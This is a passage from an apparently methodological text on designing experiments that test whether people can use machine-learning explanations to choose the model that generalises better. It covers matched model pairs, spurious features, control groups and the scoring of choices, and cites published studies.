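To see when this asymmetry holds, write $a$ for the share of generalising models that look right and $b$ for the share of failing models that do. Looking right multiplies the odds that a model generalises by $a/b$, which is 1.5 here. Looking odd divides them by $(1-b)/(1-a)$, which is 4. As long as $a$ is greater than $b$,

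$$\frac{1-b}{1-a} > \frac{a}{b} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad a+b>1.$$

So with equal numbers of good and bad models, odd reasons are stronger evidence than familiar ones whenever most models look right. Most models are likely to look right if people understand the task well and even the weaker candidates have learned sensible features, or if the explanation method tends to give familiar reasons for any model.

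The asymmetry reverses when most models look odd, which might happen because people know little about the useful features or because the highlights are messy. Suppose that only 40% of generalising models and 10% of failing ones look right. Then looking right raises the probability of generalising from 50% to 80%, while looking odd lowers it only to 40%, because most generalising models look odd too.

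If $b$ is greater than $a$, looking right is evidence that a model will fail. This could happen if developers used attractive explanations to hide the faults of their worst models, as in the bail experiment. If 60% of generalising models and 90% of failing ones looked right, the probability of generalising would fall to 40% for a model that looked right and rise to 80% for one that looked odd.

Unfaithful explanations weaken the evidence even when nobody intends to mislead. If half of all explanations have nothing to do with the model, and 80% of these look right, the earlier rates of 90% and 60% become 85% and 70%. An explanation that looks right then raises the probability that the model generalises to only 55%, and one that looks odd lowers it to 33%.

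Estimating the true rates would require many models whose performance in use was known, and people who judged the explanations without knowing that performance. The rates would apply only to similar tasks, explanation methods and judges.

The same figures show how well people could choose between two models. Suppose that exactly one of them generalises, and that the original rates of 90% and 60% apply to each independently. In 42% of pairs, one model looks right and the other looks odd, and the one that looks right is the better model six times out of seven. In the other 58%, both look right or both look odd, so people have to guess. Overall, they would choose correctly with probability

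$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2} = 0.65.$$

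## Building model pairs with subtle differences

An experiment needs pairs of models that can't be told apart by validation accuracy, including some in which the better model makes its predictions for less familiar reasons. Otherwise, it tests only whether people prefer familiar reasons. Researchers can build such pairs deliberately, but the order of the steps matters.

### Fixing the conditions of use

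The researcher first decides where the models will be used, because that determines which one is better. A researcher who first trains two models and then looks for data on which they differ will usually find some, and the "better" model will be whichever one happens to suit those data.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe three kinds of stress test, which check for behaviour that ordinary validation misses:

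- A shifted evaluation measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as photographs from a new camera.
- A stratified evaluation measures performance separately for each group, such as patients with different skin types.
- A contrastive evaluation changes one detail of an input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't, for example when "a man" becomes "a woman".

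A shifted evaluation suits most selection tasks because it gives each model a single score under conditions that the researcher can describe to participants. A stratified evaluation is better for deciding which model is safer for a particular group, and its results may point to a different model. Contrastive evaluations can show why a model fails, but not how often that failure would matter in use.

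### Matching the models on validation accuracy

The next step is to find two models that perform differently in use but equally well in validation. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in an experiment with simulated users. Their experiment is a good template because they controlled exactly what was wrong with the data.

The experiment used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Each set was split into 1,280 reviews for training, 320 for validation and 400 for testing. Ten artificial features were then added. Each appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other in the training and validation reviews, but in 10% of both classes in the test reviews. If the features occurred independently, a classifier using only them could get about two thirds of the validation reviews right, but it would do no better than chance on the test reviews.

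The classifiers were random forests, each combining the votes of 30 decision trees. The researchers kept training pairs until they had two forests whose validation accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 points. One validation review accounts for about 0.3 points, so the two forests must have classified the same number of validation reviews correctly. On the test set, they differed by at least 20 reviews.

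Matching the models' validation accuracy also stops people from finding the better model just by counting correct answers. On a random sample of validation examples, both models get the same number right on average, so people who chose this way would pick the better model only half the time. Anyone who does reliably better must have learned something from the explanations or from the kinds of mistakes each model makes.

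The measured gap in test accuracy is uncertain. If exactly one of the two forests is right on a fifth of the test reviews, a 5-point gap has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Someone who trains many pairs and keeps those with large gaps will tend to keep pairs whose gaps are large partly by chance.

Chance can account for most of the difference in test error between training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports on 1,000 copies of a BERT model, each fine-tuned with a different random seed. Their error rates on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation of their true error rates was only 0.21. The top 15% of runs on the validation set were just 0.09 points better than average on the test set. For a larger BERT model, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the differences were real.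 A researcher cannot tell from one test set whether a gap between two models is real, and should measure it again on new data from the same conditions of use.

### What the simulated users knew

Each of Ribeiro and colleagues' simulated users saw explanations of a few validation reviews from both forests and marked every artificial feature in those explanations as untrustworthy. The program then counted how many of all the validation predictions depended on a marked feature. For LIME, a prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing the marked features from LIME's weighted sum would change the answer. The greedy method gives no weights, so a prediction counted as untrustworthy if its explanation contained any marked feature. The simulated user chose the forest with fewer untrustworthy predictions.

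Over 800 runs, LIME led to the right choice more often than the greedy method. Submodular pick helped most when the user saw only a few reviews. This shows that LIME's explanations contained information about which forest would generalise, even though validation accuracy did not.

It does not show that people could use that information. A simulated user always identifies the artificial features correctly, so it never objects to a useful word or accepts a spurious feature because it sounds sensible. People have to judge for themselves whether a word like "script" will be useful elsewhere, and belief bias can mislead them when they do.

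Simulated users are still useful for checking a pair before recruiting anyone. If a simulated user with perfect knowledge of the features cannot find the better model, the explanations probably do not reveal the difference, and people will not find it either. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes a more cautious approach: training a program to do the participants' task and comparing its results with real people's. That comparison covered tasks such as forward prediction and finding faults in data, so it is weaker evidence about choosing between models.

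### Pairs that ordinary training produces

Matched pairs also arise without artificial features, through the underspecification described earlier. To test for it, D'Amour and colleagues retrain a model several times with different random seeds, confirm that the copies have nearly the same validation accuracy, and run a stress test on each.

Fifty separately trained copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the best and worst copies probably differed by about ten points. On photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation was 0.2 points. Retraining therefore produces useful pairs for some conditions of use but hardly any for others.

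The differences can be much larger. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. On held-out data, all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested the models on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The weakest models had apparently learned to say that a sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first one. Even the best score was modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. McCoy and colleagues published all 100 models, so a researcher could pick a pair without training anything.

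The problem persists in newer systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recogniser on audiobooks with six different seeds. Across seeds, the share of words it got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection of recordings. The seed that did best on audiobooks did worst on Common Voice. Training on a larger and more varied dataset reduced the seed's effect on differences between demographic groups but did not remove it.

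Larger models may offer fewer such pairs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of language models trained with different seeds. Larger models grew more alike late in training, while smaller ones never did. However, models that make similar predictions on ordinary text may still behave differently in unfamiliar conditions.

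Rather than rely on chance to produce a good pair, researchers can design training data that two rules fit equally well. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. The first rule required equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The second also required the brackets to nest properly, so "(())" passes but "))((" fails. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. All the networks reached at least 99% validation accuracy, and the researchers then tested them on strings that only the first rule accepts. Most networks followed one rule or the other, though a few judged a string by its first bracket.

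The networks' attention patterns, which show how much weight a network gives to each bracket, helped to predict which rule it would follow. Li and colleagues needed only the patterns for familiar strings, so they could detect the difference before the conditions changed. But the patterns did not always explain the behaviour they predicted. When the researchers replaced the attention with equal weights, some networks followed the nesting rule more closely, so their original attention had been working against the rule it helped to predict. An explanation can therefore help people choose the better model without showing how it works.

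### A ladder of gaps

A series of model pairs, with differences ranging from obvious to subtle, shows where people stop being able to find the difference, while a single pair shows only whether they can find one particular difference. González and colleagues used two levels, LOW and MEDIUM, but as noted earlier, several things changed between them. It is better to keep the kind of model and the explanation method the same and change one thing at a time.

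With artificial features, the researcher can control how strongly the training data encourage a model to rely on them. Suppose there are ten independent features, five for each class, and each appears in 10% of the opposite class. The table shows how accurate a classifier could be if it used only those features, though it would always score 50% in deployment.

| Frequency in its own class | Accuracy in training and validation |
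|---|---|
| 50% | 92% |
| 30% | 78% |
| 20% | 66% |
| 10% | 50% |

One model in each pair learns from these data, and the other from data in which the features appear equally often in both classes. The two models should differ less once deployed with each successive row. In the last row there is no spurious signal, so neither model should be better. That pair is worth including because a consistent preference for one model would show that people were responding to something irrelevant, such as tidier highlights.

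A stronger spurious signal raises the validation accuracy of the model that uses it, which makes it harder to match the two models' accuracies. The researcher can try many seeds, or weaken that model by training it on fewer reviews, but training on fewer reviews changes more than the spurious features. If the accuracies still differ, participants should not see the accuracy figures.

A second series of model pairs can vary how easily people notice the fault while keeping the performance gap about the same. The spurious features could be meaningless strings of letters in the first pair, reviewers' names in the next, and ordinary words about the product in the last. If people identified the better model in the first pair but not in the last, the size of the gap could not explain the difference.

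The smallest usable gap depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. To show that one model is better than another, they need enough test data to measure the difference. To show that one training method is better, they also need to account for variation between random seeds. Ginjala and colleagues estimate that two single runs must differ by at least 2.77 standard deviations of the results across seeds for the difference to be distinguishable from seed variation. This figure is $1.96 \times \sqrt{2}$, because both runs vary. They estimated the standard deviations from six seeds and describe the resulting sample sizes as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

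Repeated training can also mislead researchers who keep only the luckiest runs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares models by how often one can prove that a small change to an image will not change their answer. For handwritten digits, the models' scores on two test sets had a correlation of at least 96.6%. For images of frost on Mars, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%, so the best model on one set might not be the best on the other.

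### Crossing appearance with performance

To tell whether people choose by familiarity, researchers need a crossed design as well as subtle differences between models. In a crossed design, the more familiar-looking model is better in some pairs and worse in the others. The four kinds of syllogism separate belief from logic in the same way.

A researcher can make a model that looks right but fails by training it to rely on a feature that people expect to matter but that will stop predicting the answer after deployment. The model that looks odd but generalises should instead rely on a feature that keeps its predictive value, even though people do not expect it to matter. Both features must predict the answer about equally well in training, or the models will not have the same validation accuracy.

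D'Amour and colleagues' study of genetic risk scores shows how interchangeable such features can be. Many genetic variants are so strongly correlated that developers group them into clusters and use only one from each. The researchers built 1,000 models to predict pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants. The models did about equally well on held-out data from British people, but their performance varied far more on data from non-British people. Performance on the two groups was only weakly correlated, at 0.135.

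The same method could work with words. A researcher could train two classifiers on dishwasher reviews, letting one use "quiet" but not "after", and the other use "after" but not "quiet". People would expect "quiet" to count in a dishwasher's favour. "After" might predict complaints because people write that a machine "broke after a week", even though the word looks meaningless. The researcher would adjust the other words available to each classifier until their validation accuracy matched. Which classifier was better would then depend on where a company used them.

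| Reviews in use | What changes | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Dishwashers, from a shop that asks how long after delivery the customer is writing | "After" appears in nearly every review | The one that relies on "quiet" |
| Loudspeakers | "Quiet" becomes a complaint | The one that relies on "after" |

The model that looks right is better in the first case, where the odd one fails, and the reverse is true in the second. The models and their explanations are the same in both cases, so one model's neater highlights cannot explain why people succeed more often in one case than the other. Someone who always preferred the familiar reason would average 50% across the two cases, the same as guessing, so the researcher must look at the two kinds of pair separately.

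This example is invented, so a researcher would have to measure both models on real reviews. The effect of "after" might be too weak, or the models might share so many other words that their explanations barely differ.

Existing models could also supply some pairs. The explanations of the BERT models that ignored word order may look right, because the words two sentences share are sensible to highlight. A model that handled the grammar correctly might highlight the same words, so the two would look much alike but behave differently in use. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, 2023) shows that one layer's attention in a network that checks brackets can be almost random while the network still does its job, so a sound model could look odd to participants who can read attention patterns. The earlier example of a model that uses age to interpret blood pressure would suit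 doctors better.

### Measuring alignment

The researcher should measure how well each model matches people's beliefs rather than infer it from accuracy, as González and colleagues did. This is essential in a crossed design because, in some pairs, the more accurate model is meant to match those beliefs less well.

The marked words suggested earlier for the reading-comprehension models can be used to score explanations. Suppose ten people mark the words they would rely on in a dishwasher review, before they see any explanations. One model highlights "quiet", "love" and "machine", which nine, ten and two people marked, so it scores an average of 70%. The other highlights "after", "love" and "week", which one, ten and four people marked, so it scores 50%. Both models should highlight the same number of words, because people may prefer longer explanations simply for their length.

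Raters judging how reasonable each explanation looks can notice things that don't show up when its highlights are compared with the marked words, such as highlights scattered over several sentences. If a model's highlights match the marked words but raters still find them unreasonable, the problem may be the way they are displayed.

In both cases, the people who provide the marks or ratings should not be the participants, and should not know which model is better. They should judge how good each reason is for sorting dishwasher reviews, without being told about loudspeakers. If they knew about the loudspeakers, many would realise that "quiet" is not praise for a loudspeaker, and their answers would measure how well they could predict generalisation. A separate group could make that prediction, to check that ordinary knowledge is enough to identify the better model.

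People may also disagree. Workers in the newsgroup experiment mostly agreed about which words to remove, but those words were plainly irrelevant, and people might agree much less about a subtle fault. An average of 50% could mean that everyone has mild doubts about a model, or that half the people think it sensible and half think it absurd. If opinions are divided, the researcher should ask each participant what they believe before the task.

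Alignment also has to be measured again for each explanation method, because the same model may look odder with integrated gradients than with gradients. A pair that is crossed with one method might not be crossed with another.

### Invented subjects

A researcher can avoid having to measure people's beliefs by choosing a subject about which they have none. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, asked people about a system that recommended recipes and medicines to aliens. Its explanations were rules, such as one linking an alien's mood and the weather to the foods it would accept. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check whether one followed from the rules, or say whether a change in circumstances would change the answer.

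The researchers tried to exclude outside knowledge. A dictionary defined terms such as "spices" so that everyone used the same meanings, and the medicines had made-up names. Each question was about a different alien, which discouraged people from applying what they had learned from the last one. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to control their length and complexity. In a similar experiment, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), half of the recommendations followed from the rules, so people could not do well by always giving the same answer.

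González and colleagues suggest using invented subjects to control belief bias, but note that they may not suit every task. They suit forward prediction well, since people can work out what a model will do from its rules alone. They suit choosing between models less well, because removing people's beliefs also removes the knowledge that a real reviewer would use to recognise a spurious feature. For example, someone who knows nothing about aliens cannot tell whether a link between being grumpy and liking dairy will hold in new data.

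The researcher could restore some of that knowledge by teaching it. One group might learn that aliens choose food by the weather, and another that they choose it by mood. The same model would then match one group's beliefs and contradict the other's, so alignment would vary while the models and their explanations stayed the same. This is hard to do with real subjects. The brief lesson about butterflies described earlier made students trust models that used the right part of the image, so a lesson about aliens might work too. All the questions would have to be about the same population of aliens, because people cannot judge generalisation if the cases are unrelated.

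Beliefs from a short lesson may be easier to give up than those a doctor has formed over twenty years. An experiment about fictional aliens can show whether belief alignment changes people's choices when everything else stays the same. But to estimate how often real reviewers would choose the wrong model, researchers need a subject those reviewers know.

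## Choosing what participants see and what they are told

Once researchers have a pair of models, they must decide which explanations to show, for which inputs, with what other information, and to whom. These choices can determine whether people pick the better model, so a result from one display may not hold for another.

### Predictions beside the explanations

People who see a model's predictions and explanations together may judge it mainly by the predictions. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. For each model, they saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and heatmaps, then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 (definitely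 not) to 5 (definitely).

One model was sound. Another had learned from photographs in which each breed always appeared against its own background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees and a canyon for the beagle. A third, the mislabelled model, had learned from completely random labels. The table shows the median ratings.

| Model | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
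| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Learned backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Mislabelled | 1 | 2 | 1 |

(The last row may have SmoothGrad and integrated gradients the wrong way round. The paper also gives SmoothGrad a mean of 1.31 for this model, which is impossible with a median of 2 if nobody can rate below 1.)

Participants rejected the mislabelled model, overwhelmingly because of its predictions. They did the same with a model whose last layer the researchers had reset, and with the sound model when it had to classify breeds it had never seen. This was sensible, since people can see that a beagle labelled as a pug is a mistake without looking at a heatmap. These ratings therefore tell us little about whether the heatmaps were useful.

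The model that had learned backgrounds was a better test because participants saw it classify dogs on those backgrounds, so its predictions were probably mostly right. Most people said the heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Its average rating was slightly higher than the sound model's with integrated gradients (3.05 against 2.81) but much lower with SmoothGrad (1.98 against 3.77). The choice of explanation method could therefore have changed which model people preferred.

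Even the SmoothGrad result does not prove that the heatmaps exposed the fault. The photographs had altered backgrounds, and seeing every dog of one breed in front of the same waterfall might have made people suspicious without the heatmaps. Measuring that effect would have required a group that saw only the photographs and predictions.

It is usually better to show participants the predictions and choose inputs for which the predictions do not reveal the better model. Hiding the predictions would stop people from relying on them, but it would also make the task less realistic and the heatmaps hard to interpret, because people would not know which answer each heatmap explains.

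### Inputs that contain the fault

A heatmap cannot highlight a spurious feature that is missing from the image. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

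To study the problem, the researchers needed models that definitely relied on a particular feature. They added a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one category. In hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag on images of children who had not reached puberty. They then calculated each model's spurious score. Let $x$ be an image without the tag, $x^{+}$ the same image with the tag added, $f$ the model's answer, and $j$ the category that had the tag in training. The score is

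$$P\bigl(f(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr).$$

Suppose the model puts 200 untagged X-rays in categories other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag makes it classify 180 of them as "pre-puberty", its spurious score is 0.9. The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the features, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three features and every category. This check is worth doing before any experiment with people, because a model trained on tagged images might not have learned to use the tag.

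They also measured how similar the heatmaps were, on a scale where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. They made three comparisons:

- **Known-signal measure:** the spurious model's heatmap for a tagged image, compared with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. A high score is good.
- **Cause-for-concern measure:** the two models' heatmaps for an untagged image. A high score is bad, because someone who does not know about the tag would see little difference between the models.
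- **False-alarm measure:** the two models' heatmaps for a tagged image. A high score is bad, because the normal model would look as if it relied on the tag too.

These are the average scores for hand X-rays with two of the methods tested.

| Measure | SmoothGrad, tag | Guided Backpropagation, tag | SmoothGrad, blur | Guided Backpropagation, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
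| Cause for concern | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Guided Backpropagation was better at highlighting a known tag, but it made the two models look more alike, with or without the tag. Neither method reliably highlighted the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps would not reveal an unknown tag. This could be true even though SmoothGrad's cause-for-concern score of 0.39 means that the two models' heatmaps for untagged images were only weakly similar. The heatmaps could differ without either one looking wrong, and nothing in an untagged image would lead a person to think of tags. Comparing the heatmaps of two normal models would show how much difference to expect when neither has a fault.

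Researchers should include inputs that contain the suspected feature, and explain the prediction that the feature encourages. Submodular pick favours features that appear in many explanations, but it cannot find a feature that is missing from the pool of inputs. Participants should also see both models' explanations for the same inputs. If only one model's images had tags, people might reject that model because its heatmaps highlighted the tags, even though the other model's heatmaps would have highlighted them too.

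### Naming the defect

The same researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment, again from 1 to 5. They told one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on a spurious signal and did not tell the other.

Participants saw either only the model's predictions or one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV results, or a ranking of the most influential training examples. TCAV measures how strongly the model's score for a category responds to a concept, such as a hospital tag, that someone has defined with example images.

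| What participants saw | Normal model, not warned | Spurious model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No group clearly rejected the spurious model without a warning, and only people who saw TCAV did so with one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods may be of little use for finding faults that nobody suspects.

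The results are somewhat more encouraging for choosing between two models, because a model rated 3 is not rejected but still ranks below one rated 4. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal model's median rating was a point higher than the spurious model's, whether or not people had a warning. With predictions alone, the medians were equal without a warning, and the spurious model's was higher with a warning. But nobody in this study chose between models, and the medians don't show how often one person would have preferred the normal model.

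Naming the defect did not increase the difference between the two models' ratings. With TCAV, the warning lowered both medians by a point, which suggests that people became stricter overall rather than better at telling the models apart. With predictions only, it lowered only the normal model's rating. But medians on a five-point scale are coarse and might not show smaller improvements.

TCAV can also detect a defect only if someone has thought of it first. It can measure reliance on a hospital tag only if someone has collected images with hospital tags, and its scores for other concepts do not reveal that reliance. A display that lists "hospital tag" among its concepts therefore gives participants a hint, even if the instructions never mention the tag.

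Whether to tell participants about the defect depends on what the researcher wants to know. Naming it tests whether an explanation can confirm a suspicion, while leaving it unnamed is closer to most deployment decisions, in which nobody knows what is wrong. If participants get a warning, it should apply to both models, and some pairs should contain no such defect, so that people who reject every model are not credited with spotting it.

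A middle option is to describe where the models will be used without naming the fault. Researchers might tell participants that the models will go to a hospital that does not tag its X-rays. Participants would then have the information a real reviewer would have, but would still need to notice the tag and work out why it matters.

### Explanations during practice and during the test

People can see explanations while they learn about the models, while they answer the test questions, or both. The timing may have mattered in the train-and-bus experiment by Im and colleagues. Accuracy was 80.0% when SmoothGrad heatmaps appeared only during practice and 48.9% when they also appeared during the test. Neither figure differed significantly from the 67.8% for people without heatmaps.

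The evidence is weak. The study had 42 usable participants spread over seven groups, and the 80.0% comes from five people and the 48.9% from six. The published margins of error match a calculation that treats each person's 15 answers as independent. But someone who misunderstands one of the models may get many answers wrong for the same reason, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Grad-CAM showed no similar drop.

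Participants' written descriptions suggest how the timing affected them. Seven of the 18 people who saw heatmaps only during practice said they matched each test image to similar examples. Only one of the 18 who saw heatmaps throughout said this, and three described only reading the heatmaps. Relying on the heatmaps could be a poor strategy, because people interpreted them inconsistently. In the group that scored 48.9%, one participant thought the better model treated fewer pixels as important, and another thought it treated more as important.

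Explanations can leak the answer, which is one reason to remove them from the test. Jacovi and Goldberg, for example, imagine a system that highlights punctuation whenever it is wrong. But someone choosing a model for deployment would normally see the explanations, so the test needs to include them if it is meant to measure how well people choose with explanations available. Without them, it measures what people have learned about the models.

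The 32 practice examples may have revealed too much, because they showed both models' predictions. One person in the group without heatmaps worked out error rates that amount to 7 mistakes for the better model and 15 for the other. Anyone who did the same could choose which model to deploy without considering why either model made mistakes. Choosing practice examples on which both models make the same number of mistakes would prevent this.

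### Accurate details that mislead

Extra information can make a bad model look better even when all of it is true. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 people a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, which is required to practise law. The model predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass.

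Each participant judged eight candidates. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this, plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates from the training data. None of the added information showed what the model relied on.

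People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. They also reported more trust in it than the first group did. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group worked out exactly what the model did.

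The accuracy figure is a good example of a true but misleading detail. The model was right 93.7% of the time, but 94.8% of candidates passed, so predicting a pass for everyone would have been more accurate.

The participants judged only one model, and the study does not show which details had the most effect. Still, it suggests that selection tasks should show the same kinds and amount of information for both models. If only one model came with charts, people might choose it because of them. Experimenters should leave out validation accuracy unless they are testing how people weigh it against explanations.

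### Letting people edit inputs

People can also change an input and see how the model responds, instead of only looking at explanations. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested this with models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. The 173 participants first guessed the model's verdict on a review. They then had up to three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident in its verdict, without altering what the review said about the hotel. For example, they could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not add a complaint about the staff. The model's prediction and confidence updated as they typed.

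Each person worked on 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews. Highlighted words appeared only in the practice reviews, where they also updated after each edit, and a control group never saw them. Participants made about 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the model's response to around 225 different texts. The table shows the results for a BERT classifier, with all the reviews in the first column of figures and only the test reviews in the second.

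| Explanation during practice | Verdicts guessed correctly | Verdicts reversed by editing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a linear model | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| The same weights, plus a list of 40 words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

The linear model in the last two rows had learned to imitate BERT's predictions. The list gave the 20 words the linear model most associated with genuine reviews and the 20 it most associated with fake ones.

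No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, so the researchers would have found no difference between the methods if they had measured only guesses. When editing, however, people who had seen the word list reversed significantly more verdicts than the control group. Editing also let the researchers distinguish temporary help from learning. With integrated gradients, people reversed 23.6% of verdicts during practice, compared with 15.0% in the control group, but this advantage nearly disappeared once the highlights were removed.

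Editing inputs helps people choose between models because it does not depend on whether an explanation is faithful. In the newsgroup experiment, people could have deleted "Posting" from a message and seen which classifier changed its answer. Editing can also separate features that normally occur together. The misleading explanations of the bail model worked because different features led to the same predictions. Changing one feature at a time would have helped show which features the model used.

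Editing still does not show whether a feature will remain predictive after deployment, so people would have to judge that for themselves. Arora and colleagues did not ask anyone to choose between models. Every group could edit, so the study does not measure how much editing helped. The study was also demanding, taking each person about 90 minutes.

### Who judges

The participants should resemble the people who would make the real decision in their knowledge of both the subject and machine learning. Subject knowledge helps someone recognise that a hospital tag is irrelevant to a child's age. Knowledge of machine learning may help them interpret a heatmap, but doesn't guarantee that they can. All the participants in Im and colleagues' study had some experience with machine learning, yet two of them read the same heatmaps in opposite ways.

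Subject knowledge also affects how much people can learn from predictions. Adebayo and colleagues chose dog breeds for their 2020 study partly because they were familiar with the breeds. They note that people might rely less on predictions in a subject they know nothing about. For example, someone who cannot tell a beagle from a boxer would not notice if one was labelled as the other.

Combining results from people with different levels of knowledge can hide these effects. The 200 participants in the 2022 study included 30 machine-learning researchers and 52 people with no knowledge of the field, but the medians cover all of them together. It would be better to record how much each participant knows about the subject and about machine learning, and to recruit enough people at each level to analyse them separately. Participants should also have as much time as a real reviewer would, since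 time pressure may increase belief bias.

### The controls a study needs

People who choose the better model after seeing explanations may have learned something from the explanations, judged by the predictions, or paid more attention because there were highlights to look at. Separating these possibilities requires control groups.

The most important control is a group that sees the same inputs and predictions without explanations, because comparing people's accuracy with 50% would overstate how much the explanations help.

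A second group should see random explanations, with the same number of highlighted words or about the same highlighted area as the real ones, because highlights can affect people even if they contain no information. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes a study in which highlighted words made people trust a model's predictions more, even when the words were chosen at random. In an experiment reported in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions when they saw uninformative explanations than when they saw none. A method that beats random highlights might therefore still be no better than showing nothing, so a study needs both groups.

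A third group should see an oracle, an artificial explanation that the researchers design to reveal the answer. Im and colleagues' oracle highlighted a vehicle, if there was one, for a model that detected a bus or train, and some other object for a model that detected neither. If the two models agreed, it highlighted the same object for both, but more brightly for the more confident model. The difference between the heatmaps always indicated the right answer, but the oracle did not significantly improve people's choices. If an oracle barely helps, poor results with real heatmaps are not good evidence that those heatmaps lack useful information. The task may be confusing, people may need more practice, or the study may be too small.

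As an invented example, suppose that people choose the better model 60% of the time with predictions only, 57% with random highlights, 70% with real explanations and 90% with an oracle. Real explanations improve accuracy by 10 percentage points over predictions alone, which is the figure that matters to a developer deciding whether to use them. The 13-point gap between real explanations and random highlights shows how much the content of the explanations matters. The oracle result shows that a clearer explanation could improve accuracy by another 20 points.

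The last control is to include examples on which both models give the same answer. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used only such examples so that people had to choose by the explanations. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) describes a stricter version, in which workers compared explanations for only the 166 of 200 test film reviews that both models had classified correctly. Workers could also answer that the two explanations were equally good.

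If both models always make the same predictions and the display does not show their confidence, participants who see only predictions have no basis for choosing between the models and should score about 50%. If they score much higher, something else in the display must be revealing the answer, such as the better model always appearing on the left.

Two models can differ in accuracy only on inputs where they disagree, so participants who see only examples where the models agree cannot see the mistakes that make one model less accurate. Examples of agreement are useful for testing an explanation method, but someone choosing a model to deploy should also see examples where the models disagree.

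## Scoring the choices

The percentage of correct choices reflects both how well people can tell which model generalises and how strongly they prefer the familiar-looking one. Researchers can estimate the two separately with a crossed design, in which the familiar-looking model generalises better in some pairs and worse in others. They also need to know how far chance could explain a result, which depends on the number of people as well as the number of choices.

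### Separating ability from preference

In a hypothetical experiment, people choose the belief-aligned model 95% of the time when it is the better model and 70% of the time when it is the worse one. Because these rates differ, people must be responding to something besides familiarity, but they still choose wrongly in most pairs where the belief-aligned model is worse.

Signal detection theory is a method for separating people's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to give one answer. For paired choices, it assumes that each model gives a person an impression of how well it will generalise. These impressions vary randomly, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1, but the better model's impression is higher by $d$ on average. This $d$ is the person's sensitivity. The person also gives the aligned model a bonus, $b$, and chooses whichever model then comes out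 ahead. The difference between two impressions has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so

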